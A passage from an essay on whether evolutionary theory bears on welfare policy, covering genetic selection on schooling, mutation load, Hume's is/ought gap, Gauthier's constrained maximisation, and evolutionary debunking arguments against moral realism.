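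The score captures only a small part of the genetic influence on schooling, so the real change could be larger. Suppose genes account for 30 per cent of the differences in schooling, eight times as much as the Icelandic score does. If the unmeasured part behaves like the measured part, the whole genetic component falls 2.8 times as fast, and each unit has 2.8 times the effect on schooling. Average schooling would then fall by about half a year per century if nothing else changed.

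The direction of selection can change over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found that the genetic predictor of schooling had risen over the long term, the opposite of the recent Icelandic trend. Selection is also weaker than differences in family size suggest, because genes account for only about 15 per cent of those differences, according to an estimate cited in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*. Progress Educational Trust's *education genes linked to lower fertility are declining* reports the view of Kari Stefansson, the senior author of the Icelandic study, that better schools may well outweigh the genetic decline.

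Welfare can itself improve the next generation. In a 2016 study, Anna Aizer and colleagues examined the sons of poor American mothers who applied between 1911 and 1935 for Mothers' Pensions, the country's first government cash welfare. Sons of mothers who received the money got about a third of a year more schooling and lived about a year longer than sons of rejected applicants. At the larger of the two estimates, genetic decline would take about sixty years to reduce schooling by that much. A decline that continued for centuries would eventually exceed the gain, but the evidence on benefits and births suggests that welfare causes only a small part of the decline.

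### Mutations and medicine

In *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016), the geneticist Michael Lynch sets out a different worry, that modern life lets harmful new mutations persist. A newborn has about 100 mutations that neither parent had. If one in a hundred is harmful, and each harmful one lowers fitness by about 1 per cent, then fitness falls by about 1 per cent per generation unless selection removes them. A less cautious calculation gives 5 per cent. Lynch thinks that medicine and comfortable living now prevent selection from removing such mutations, and that rich societies could notice changes within about a century.

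He checked the figure against mice with faulty DNA repair, which mutate about 6.7 times as fast as humans. Their litters shrank by 3.35 per cent per generation, and dividing by 6.7 gives 0.5 per cent for humans. But the mice were closely inbred, which brings out harmful recessive mutations that mostly stay hidden in people.

The philosopher Maxwell, in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, replies that a mutation's effect on fitness depends on the environment. Type 1 diabetes was once fatal in childhood, but people with insulin now have nearly as many children as anyone else. Lynch's 1 per cent loss is a loss of fitness in a world without insulin. Lynch could answer that dependence on insulin is still a burden, and he does say that such conditions have costs. But a burden on health budgets matters less than the decay of the species, and it would build up slowly. By Lynch's formula, if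 medicine removes nine-tenths of the harm that a typical mutation does, the mutation takes about 700 generations, or roughly 17,500 years, to get halfway to its new, higher frequency.

Researchers also disagree about how far selection has relaxed. Children of older fathers carry more new mutations, and Ruben Arslan and colleagues found in 2017 that these children were less likely to survive and reproduce in four Western populations, including one from the twentieth century. They took this as a sign that selection still removes harmful mutations. Woodley of Menie, Sarraf and Fernandes (2018), in *Mutation accumulation is still potentially problematic, despite declining paternal age*, object that selection may not remove them fast enough to stop them accumulating.

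If Lynch is right, his argument applies to eye care and heart surgery at least as much as to the welfare state. It gives no reason to let the poor go without help while treating the rich, who can buy the most medicine.

### Evolutionary arguments for helping

Some writers have used evolutionary ideas to defend help for the poor. Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, travelled in Siberia in the 1860s and looked for the fierce competition within species that he expected from reading Darwin. He mostly saw animals struggling against the weather, often together. Thousands of deer gathered from a huge area to cross the Amur at its narrowest point before the snow came. In *Mutual Aid* (1902) he argued that the species whose members help each other most are the most likely to thrive, and he traced the same habit through villages, guilds, trade unions and lifeboat crews.

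Kropotkin was right that selection can favour cooperation. But he usually argued from the good of the species, which doesn't explain why free riders don't take over. Biologists needed later theories of kinship, reciprocity and group competition to explain that. Kropotkin is also hard to cite in defence of the welfare state, because he thought states had destroyed the guilds and village communities that used to look after people.

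*Complex Adaptation and Permissionless Innovation*, Lehto's 2021 doctoral thesis, applies evolution to ideas and ways of living. It argues that societies adapt when many people try new things and others copy what works, and that a basic income would let poor people take part. Suppose a business costs 10,000 to start and has a one-in-five chance of bringing in 80,000. On average it gains 6,000, but a family with only 10,000 in savings would be reckless to try it. With a guaranteed income the family could survive the failure, so society would get more experiments.

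This reverses social Darwinism, since the process Lehto wants to encourage selects among projects and spares the people who try them. The Kenyan trial gives his argument some support, since longer payments led to more new businesses. Lehto also considers the objection that some recipients would withdraw from society or harm themselves, and wants governments to adjust the scheme by experiment. His case would fail if few recipients tried anything new.

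The economist Friedrich Hayek, one of the twentieth century's best-known defenders of competition, supported a minimum income. He thought that customs and institutions evolve as groups copy what succeeds, and he criticised social Darwinists for focusing on the selection of individuals. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he supported "a sort of floor below which nobody need fall", because people in a large modern society can no longer rely on the small group they were born into. He opposed using taxes to make incomes more equal, and he meant the floor for people who could not provide for themselves, so it would not have covered someone who chose to surf instead of working.

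Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Under the figures he used, a person with no income would have received $300 a year. He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited from its relief whoever paid for it. Each donor therefore has a reason to leave the giving to others, as in a public-goods game, and people may be willing to pay only if everyone has to. Friedman did not think an income floor would stop competition from working.

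### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start to talk about what people ought to do. A conclusion about what people ought to do needs at least one premise about what they ought to do. The fifth premise of the numbered argument, that governments should not make later generations worse, meets this requirement. A shorter version, that governments should not help the weak because nature eliminates them, has no such premise. Its reasoning would also imply that short-sighted people should not wear glasses, because nature made them short-sighted.

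Most people would accept the fifth premise if nothing else were at stake. But the conclusion also needs the claim that preventing a small and uncertain loss to later generations matters more than feeding hungry people now, which Darwin denied.

G. E. Moore's open-question argument, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), is about the meaning of "good". If "good" just meant "more evolved", asking whether a more evolved thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a more evolved thing is more evolved. But we can sensibly ask whether a more evolved thing, such as a tapeworm, is good, so the two expressions don't mean the same. Moore thought this argument would defeat any definition of "good" in natural terms, and he called attempting such a definition the naturalistic fallacy.

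The usual objection to Moore's test is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to one thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. So the test doesn't prove that goodness is not a natural property, but it does show that someone who equates "good" with "more evolved" has to give a reason.

G. E. Moore accused Herbert Spencer of the naturalistic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the charge mistaken, because Spencer was a utilitarian who judged conduct by its effect on happiness. Spencer protested to John Stuart Mill when Mill seemed to suggest that he was not a utilitarian. When the biologist T. H. Huxley accused him of confusing the good with the survival of the fittest, Spencer answered that "fittest" and "best" were not equivalent.

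The defence succeeds, but it turns Spencer's case against relief into a claim about what makes people happy, which evidence can weaken. Recipients' happiness counts too, and in Manitoba a guaranteed income made wives and husbands somewhat happier. The encyclopedia notes that Spencer gave up his plan to nationalise land once he decided it would do more harm than good. He was less likely to give up his opposition to taxing one person to feed another, because he treated the right to equal freedom as absolute. As the encyclopedia points out, it is hard to believe absolute rights always produce the most happiness.

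*Social Darwinism and Natural Theodicy* (Oates, 1988) describes how Spencer, Darwin and the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace tried to reconcile the cruelty of nature with human values, often by treating suffering as necessary for progress. Huxley eventually gave up the attempt. In his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics" he argued that a society makes moral progress by combating the struggle for existence, which he called the cosmic process, rather than by imitating it. He wanted "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He also observed that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does, so a moral impulse gets no authority from having evolved.

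The following year Huxley compared society to a garden, in which the gardener protects plants that would die outside the wall. He opposed weeding out people, arguing that nobody is wise enough to choose and that the attempt would destroy the sympathy that holds a society together. Critics replied that the gardener evolved too, so ethics must be part of the cosmic process. Huxley accepted that it was, in a sense. His main point still holds, because evolution can produce both sympathy and cruelty, and people have to decide which to act on.

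### Does human nature limit what policy can do?

A more modest claim is that some policies will fail because they require too much of people. In Cato Unbound's *Darwinian Liberalism*, the political scientist Larry Arnhart lists twenty desires that he thinks evolution gave people in all societies, including parental care, property, social status and justice as reciprocity. He argues that utopian socialism failed because it tried to abolish private property and the family, and that limited government suits these desires better. He answers Hume by saying that people already judge whatever they desire to be desirable, and that the only final reason someone ought to do something is that it will help them flourish.

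That answer works better for individual prudence than for politics. Arnhart's list also includes courage in war and political rule, and one person's desire to rule conflicts with another's desire to be left alone. Knowing that both desires evolved doesn't tell us which should take priority.

Corning (2003), in *Fair Shares*, starts from a similar account of human nature but reaches a different policy. He lists fourteen basic needs that people must meet to survive and reproduce, and he also thinks philosophers exaggerate the gap between "is" and "ought". He concludes that society should first meet everyone's basic needs, then reward merit, and require everyone to contribute what they can. If one writer can derive limited government and another a guaranteed minimum from much the same account of human nature, that account is not enough to choose between them. Arnhart himself quotes the writer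 Will Wilkinson's more cautious view that evolutionary psychology can help to show which societies will not work, but not which of the workable ones to choose.

In *A Darwinian Left* (1999), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that the left should stop assuming that new economic arrangements will remake human nature, and should learn which habits vary little from one society to another, such as favouring relatives and competing for rank. He warned that reformers who abolish one hierarchy should expect another to form. But he did not think this made hierarchy good. He wanted institutions that draw on people's willingness to cooperate with others who cooperate.

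Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think such limits are less strict than they appear. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) they argue that hostility to outsiders is a flexible response, strongest where people face disease, violence or scarcity, and weaker where they feel safe. If so, a welfare state may widen people's concern for others by making them more secure, even though the narrowness of that concern supposedly limits the welfare state.

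A policy's failure supports a claim about limits only if it recurs in societies with different cultures, for a reason predicted in advance, and war or blockade does not explain it. The Israeli kibbutzim come fairly close to a test. Members joined voluntarily, shared incomes equally and, in most kibbutzim, raised children in communal houses. Over several decades, parents moved their children home to sleep, which fits Arnhart's view of parental care. Equal pay lasted much longer, and many kibbutzim gave it up only after a debt crisis in the 1980s. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that better-educated members were more likely to leave, which suggests that self-interest strained the system, but some kibbutzim still share equally.

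Comparable evidence against a basic income would be that several countries had introduced one and later dropped it because taxpayers would not keep supporting people who chose not to work. No country has yet paid everyone enough to live on.

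## Does explaining moral concern justify it or discredit it?

Human nature may allow a generous welfare state, but a taxpayer can still ask why she should support one. Hume's argument implies that evolution alone can't give her a reason. Some philosophers think self-interest can, since she already cares about her own advantage. On the mutual advantage view, the rules of justice are those that leave each party better off than they would be with no agreement. Other philosophers think evolution counts against morality, because it explains moral beliefs without giving anyone grounds for holding them.

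### The Foole's question

In the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* (1651, republished by Standard Ebooks), Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make bargains and that breaking one counts as unjust, but he asks why he should keep a bargain when breaking it benefits him, especially if the prize would put him beyond the power of everyone he cheated. For example, two farmers might agree to help each other with the harvest. Once the first has spent a week helping to bring in the second's crop, the second seems to gain nothing by returning the help.

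Hobbes answers that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can join a group, or stay in one, only if the others misjudge him. Cheating is unwise even if he gets lucky, because he can't sensibly rely on their mistakes.

This argument works well against someone who announces his policy, but less well against a Foole who keeps quiet. If a secret theft brings him 10 and carries a 1 per cent chance of expulsion, a loss of 500, he gains 5 on average. Hobbes also relied on a ruler whose punishments outweigh the gain from cheating, but no ruler can watch everybody.

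### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to answer the quiet Foole without appealing to a ruler, by comparing two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits him most on each occasion. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when cheating would benefit her more, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) explains how she decides whether to cooperate. She estimates how likely her partner is to cooperate, then compares what she can expect from cooperating with what each would get if neither cooperated.

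Suppose two strangers meet once. If both cooperate, each gets 2/3, and if both cheat, each gets 1/3. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 1 and the other gets 0. A constrained maximiser cooperates if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to do the same. A straightforward maximiser always cheats, because he gets 1/3 more by cheating whatever his partner does.

Now let half the population be constrained maximisers. If everyone could see what everyone else was like, constrained maximisers would get 2/3 from one another and 1/3 from the rest, an average of 1/2. Straightforward maximisers would get 1/3 from everybody. Gauthier admitted that people are only "translucent", so others can often tell what they are like but sometimes get it wrong. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes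 a straightforward one for her own kind, so that he cheats her. Their average payoffs are then:

- constrained: 1/3 + ½ × *p* × 1/3 − ½ × *q* × 1/3
- straightforward: 1/3 + ½ × *q* × 2/3

A constrained maximiser and a cheat both start from the 1/3 that people get when neither cooperates. The constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 when she and another constrained maximiser recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when a cheat fools her. A cheat gains 2/3 whenever he fools somebody. The constrained maximiser does better when *p* − *q* > 2*q*, or *p* > 3*q*, which means that cooperators must recognise one another more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the constrained maximiser averages 0.43 and the cheat 0.40. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, the constrained maximiser averages 0.38 and the cheat 0.43.

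If constrained maximisers make up a share *r* of the population, the ratio *p*/*q* must exceed 1 + 1/*r*, which is 11 when *r* is a tenth and about 2.1 when *r* is nine-tenths. So honesty is most advantageous where most people are already honest, and Gauthier's argument doesn't explain how a society of cheats could become honest.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 1993 that students who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance whether their partners would cooperate in a one-off game. The philosopher Derek Parfit (Parfit 2001) objected that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while being out for oneself. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to keep up the pretence. This is true of most people, but a gifted liar who fooled cooperators half the time would average 0.5, more than the honest person in either example, so Gauthier's argument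 gives mainly bad liars a reason to be honest.

The reasoning has problems even if nobody can lie. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that it holds only when one person joins a population of simple rule-followers, not when everyone is choosing what sort of person to be. Mintoff points out that if two people will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, both may wait forever. To avoid this, the philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that people look for a different trait in their partners, such as a readiness to return cooperation when the other person has gone first.

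Gauthier also has to show that if a disposition is useful to have, it is reasonable to act on it. The second farmer may have been wise to become a man who keeps his word, since otherwise nobody would have helped him. But his crop is now in, and keeping his word still takes a week of work. Threats raise the same difficulty. A man known to carry out every threat may usually get his way, but if he threatens to blow himself and someone else up and the other person defies him, carrying out the threat is still stupid.

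### Fairness as a way of choosing

The economist Ken Binmore thinks Gauthier was trying to solve a problem that has no solution. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), he argues that a payoff records what a player would choose, so by definition a player who gets more by cheating will cheat. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, replies that payoffs could instead record what people would choose when deciding alone. How they should act together would then be an open question, and Gauthier's answer would at least be coherent.

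Binmore looks for the basis of morality in repeated dealings. By the folk theorem of game theory, patient players who can monitor one another can sustain any arrangement that gives each of them more than they would get if the others set out to punish them. In Gauthier's game, each player can always get 1/3 by cheating. If Ann and Ben play it daily, they might both cooperate every day and average 2/3 each. Or Ann might cooperate every day and Ben only three days in five, giving her an average of 0.4 and him 0.8. This unequal arrangement is stable too, because Ann would be worse off if she rebelled and Ben stopped cooperating altogether.

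Self-interest can therefore keep either arrangement going, but something else has to select one. Binmore thinks a sense of fairness evolved to make that choice among foragers who had no leaders to decide for them. He compares the choice to driving on the right in France and on the left in Japan, where it matters most that everybody does the same. He also thinks that fairness norms everywhere resemble Rawls's idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. If Ann and Ben didn't know who would be who, they would choose equal cooperation, which averages 0.67, over the unequal arrangement, which averages 0.6. Binmore explains this habit of mind by food-sharing, since a hunter who doesn't know who will come home empty-handed tomorrow already has a reason to think this way.

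Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, finds a gap in Binmore's account. Binmore assumes that people have purely self-regarding preferences, so he has to say that foragers monitored one another well enough to stop free riding. But if monitoring already enforced cooperation, it is hard to see why a sense of justice would evolve. Binmore can answer that monitoring would have enforced an unequal arrangement just as well as an equal one, so people still needed a way to choose between them. That explains why people agree about what is fair, but not why some of them are fair to strangers when nobody is watching, as in anonymous experiments.

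Binmore doesn't offer his theory as support for a welfare state. He says that the sense of fairness evolved for small matters, such as who washes the dishes, and not for running a nation. He also insists that fairness balances power and doesn't replace it. A party to the bargain counts because the others would lose something if it stopped cooperating.

### People with nothing to bargain with

Some people, including some born with severe disabilities, can't threaten to stop cooperating because they have never been able to contribute. Gauthier wrote that they fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that justice should protect the weak, and that rules based on bargaining strength don't. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum traced the problem to a confusion between the people who make the rules and the people for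 whom they make them. Adults who can negotiate might draw up the rules, but it doesn't follow that the rules should benefit only them.

Gauthier's theory is harsh even towards people who could contribute. It includes a rule against improving one's position by worsening someone else's. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier, describes his example of a rich man and a starving woman. If the rich man did nothing to cause her hunger, the rule doesn't require him to give her the crumbs from his table.

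One reply is that the gap doesn't matter because kindness fills it. David Hume imagined creatures living among us who could reason but were too weak to resist us. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. But a person who depends on kindness has no claim to it if others stop being kind.

A better reply is that anybody may become disabled. *Universalism, Vulnerability, and Egalitarianism* (Lowry, 2018) discusses Jerome Bickenbach's defence of the view that disability is a universal human trait, not a misfortune of a few. Everyone begins life helpless and many end it that way, so self-interested people have good reason to insure one another against disability.

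Suppose 1,000 working adults pay into a fund that covers care after a disabling accident, and that this care costs 20,000 a person. Five other people in the same country have needed the same care since birth, and including them would add 100 to each payment. The extra 100 wouldn't reduce any member's own risk, because they all know they weren't born disabled, so purely self-interested members would vote to leave the five out. Would-be parents might want cover for a disabled child, but people who don't expect to have children would not, and prenatal tests reduce the number of parents who still face the risk. Insurance therefore justifies much of a modern welfare state, including sick pay and care in old age, but doesn't fully justify care for people born disabled.

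In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf (2011) takes up the objection that theories of justice as mutual advantage deny the vulnerable the benefits of justice. He counts people as vulnerable if they can't add anything by their own efforts to what cooperation produces, and he agrees that a theory denying them these benefits is not a proper theory of justice. He develops his own theory in a later book, *Strategic Justice*. According to Sugden (2021), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Vanderschraaf models a practice in which people aid the vulnerable.

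A village of ten can show how self-interest might sustain such a practice. Each villager needs help once a year, and each act of help takes 1 unit from the giver and gives the receiver 5. Nine villagers can help others, but the tenth, Tom, never could. If the rule is to help everyone, the nine share ten acts of help, so each gives up about 1.1 units a year and receives 5. A villager who refuses to help Tom loses the others' help, which is worth far more than the effort saved. So nobody gains by being the only one to refuse, and Tom gets help even though he can't reward or punish anyone.

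But a rule of helping everyone except Tom would be just as stable, and under it each of the nine would give 1 instead of 1.1. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the complaint that mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable at all from the complaint that whether it does is a matter of luck. A single model in which it protects them answers the first complaint, but no such model can remove the luck.

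Binmore's way of choosing seems to favor helping Tom, but it already counts him among the people whose interests matter. If the villagers didn't know which of them would be Tom, helping everyone would be worth an average of 4 units each, compared with 3.6 for leaving Tom out. But if fairness only balances power, the other nine villagers have no reason to imagine being Tom unless they care about him.

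Many people care about a disabled son or neighbour and can bargain on his behalf. Gauthier left such affection out of his theory because he wanted a morality that would bind even people who lack it. Including it would protect more people, but not an orphan whom nobody loves.

Mutual advantage also implies the same answer for Tom and the surfer, since neither contributes. Most people who object to supporting the surfer would gladly support Tom. They must be relying on another principle, such as White's principle that people who can contribute owe a contribution.

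### Two arguments that evolution discredits morality

If self-interest can't justify concern for people like Tom, defenders of that concern may say it is simply right. Binmore would reply that if humans had evolved some other way of sharing, that way would have seemed just as well founded. Two philosophers have developed similar ideas into careful arguments.

Richard Joyce asks his readers to imagine a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. If you learned that someone had slipped you the pill, you would have to stop trusting your belief until you had checked it, even though it might be true. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) he argues that moral beliefs are in this position:

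1. Humans evolved a tendency to think in terms of right and wrong because it made them more reliable cooperators.
2. That explanation works whether or not anything is really right or wrong.
3. If a belief's cause has nothing to do with its truth, people aren't justified in holding it without independent evidence.
4. There is no independent evidence for moral beliefs.
5. So people aren't justified in holding moral beliefs.

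Joyce denies that this reasoning undermines arithmetic. If three lions chase you and two give up, believing that one is left helps you only because one really is left.

Sharon Street has a narrower target. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism, the view that some things are good or right independently of everything that anyone values, or would value on reflection:

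1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has nothing to do with the independent truths about value or that it has something to do with them.
3. If it has nothing to do with them, most of our values are probably mistaken.
4. If it has something to do with them, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
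5. So realism can't account for the influence of selection on our values.

Street supports the first premise by listing judgements common across cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that someone who deliberately harms us deserves punishment. The opposite judgements would have been disastrous for anyone who held them. She thinks selection worked mostly on simpler feelings we share with other animals, which then shaped our judgements. If humans had evolved as lions did, men might feel called upon to kill other men's infants, and mothers might hardly hold it against them.

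To support the third premise, Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tide steer the boat, which could then arrive only by luck. A realist may answer that reason can correct our values. Street replies that people can test a value only against their other values, and that if selection distorted those too, the test is unreliable.

The fourth premise depends on comparing two explanations of, for example, why people think they should repay help. One is that they really should, and that seeing this helped their ancestors. The other is that the feeling works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. It led their ancestors to repay help, which brought them more help. Street thinks the second explanation is simpler and clearer, and explains more.

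Joyce thinks moral beliefs lose their justification, but Street thinks people can keep their values as long as they give up the idea that those values are correct by some independent standard. On her view, the evolution of compassion is no reason to stop being compassionate.

### How realists reply

Some realists defend the explanation that Street rejects. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail, so selection may have favoured ancestors who could detect moral facts. This is easiest to believe if moral facts are ordinary facts about how people can live together, because someone who could tell which rules kept a group at peace would have had an advantage. But the realist must then show that "right" means something like "good for cooperation", even though cooperation can also serve cruel ends.

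David Enoch proposed in 2010 that a third factor, survival, connects our values with the moral truth. Selection led our ancestors to value what helped them survive, so if survival is at least usually good, their values would have been roughly correct even though nobody detected any moral facts. But Enoch assumes that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. He can answer that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on eyesight. That seems a fair answer to a sceptic who doubts everything, but a weaker one here, because there is a specific reason to suspect these beliefs.

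Others object that the argument proves too much, a response set out in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011). If evolution undermines realism about what we have reason to do, it also undermines realism about what we have reason to believe. Yet it seems mad that what the evidence supports should depend on our attitudes. Street accepts that her argument extends this far, but many philosophers find that conclusion harder to accept than moral realism.

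T. M. Scanlon's realism avoids the fourth premise because it doesn't require our values to track anything. *Reason monolithism* (2023) grants this but argues that Scanlon's view faces another version of the dilemma. None of these replies has ended the dispute. Joyce's first premise is also open to doubt, since the evidence that humans evolved a specifically moral way of thinking is much weaker than the evidence that they evolved to care for their children and resent cheats.

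### Using the arguments on both sides

If these arguments let an opponent of welfare dismiss compassion for strangers as a leftover from life in small bands, where a stranger might become a friend, they also discredit the conviction that idlers deserve nothing. That conviction has at least as clear an evolutionary explanation. On Petersen's account, compassion for the unlucky and anger at the lazy evolved together to regulate the sharing of food. The same arguments would also discredit the belief that people should keep what they earn for their own children, which is close to two of the judgements on Street's list.

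Joyce's argument weakens the case against welfare even more. If nobody is justified in holding moral beliefs, nobody is justified in thinking that taxing the rich is unjust or that governments should protect later generations. Under Street's argument, both sides still have to argue about which of their values to keep.

Someone who wants to discredit only one side's feelings has to show that those feelings have a worse cause than the other side's. Calling generosity to strangers an evolutionary misfire isn't enough. Reading is a misfire in the same sense, because eyes evolved long before writing, and nobody distrusts a book for that reason. Factual mistakes are better grounds for discrediting a feeling. If a voter is angry at a welfare claimant because she thinks he is lazy, and records show that he has applied for forty jobs, her anger rests on an error, whatever the evolutionary origin of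 that anger.

### Does impartial concern survive?

Peter Singer thinks the arguments do favour one side. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005) he argued that many moral feelings reflect the conditions in which our ancestors lived. People feel they must save a child drowning in front of them, but feel much less obliged to save a child dying of hunger abroad. Our ancestors could help only people nearby, so this difference would have evolved whether or not distance matters morally.

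Singer took the argument further in 2012 with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. They say a moral belief is most trustworthy if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers reach it independently, and if we can't explain why people hold it, by evolution or a similar process, without assuming it is true. They think the principle that everyone's good matters equally passes all three tests. Selection favours people who put themselves, their kin and their friends first, so it is unlikely to have produced a belief in equal concern for everyone. They conclude that the belief comes from reason, as the ability to do advanced mathematics does.

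The third test is harder to pass than this suggests, because culture also spreads beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth. Norms of wide moral concern may have spread because large societies that held them grew or attracted converts, and that explanation would undermine their justification as much as a genetic one would.

The philosopher Guy Kahane raises another difficulty. The principle requires us to count everyone's good equally, but doesn't specify what is good. Singer also needs the belief that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that didn't mind injury were less likely to survive. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that anyone in pain knows directly that it is bad. Street denies that realists can exempt beliefs about pain from the evolutionary challenge.

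Singer has long argued that people who reason with others to defend their own interests end up having to treat everyone's interests alike. But someone who notices that she cares about her own child and not a stranger's could become consistent by caring about both or about neither. She chooses to care about both because she already loves her child, and that love is one of the partial feelings Singer distrusts. Many people would also count it against impartiality if it required a father to save two strangers and let his daughter drown. Singer can reply that children do best when their parents love them more than they love others, so an impartial person would want parents to be partial. This defends parental love as a general practice but doesn't settle what the father should do.

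Even if Singer is right, his argument supports the welfare state only indirectly. It counts against giving the idle man's hunger less weight because he is idle, though it would allow a work requirement that did more good than harm. But it gives no special weight to fellow citizens. A payment of $1,000 does far more for a poor family in rural Kenya than for almost anyone in Sweden, so an impartial taxpayer would send much of the money abroad. Citizens could justify keeping it at home as a way of insuring one another, but that argument rests on mutual advantage and doesn't cover Tom.
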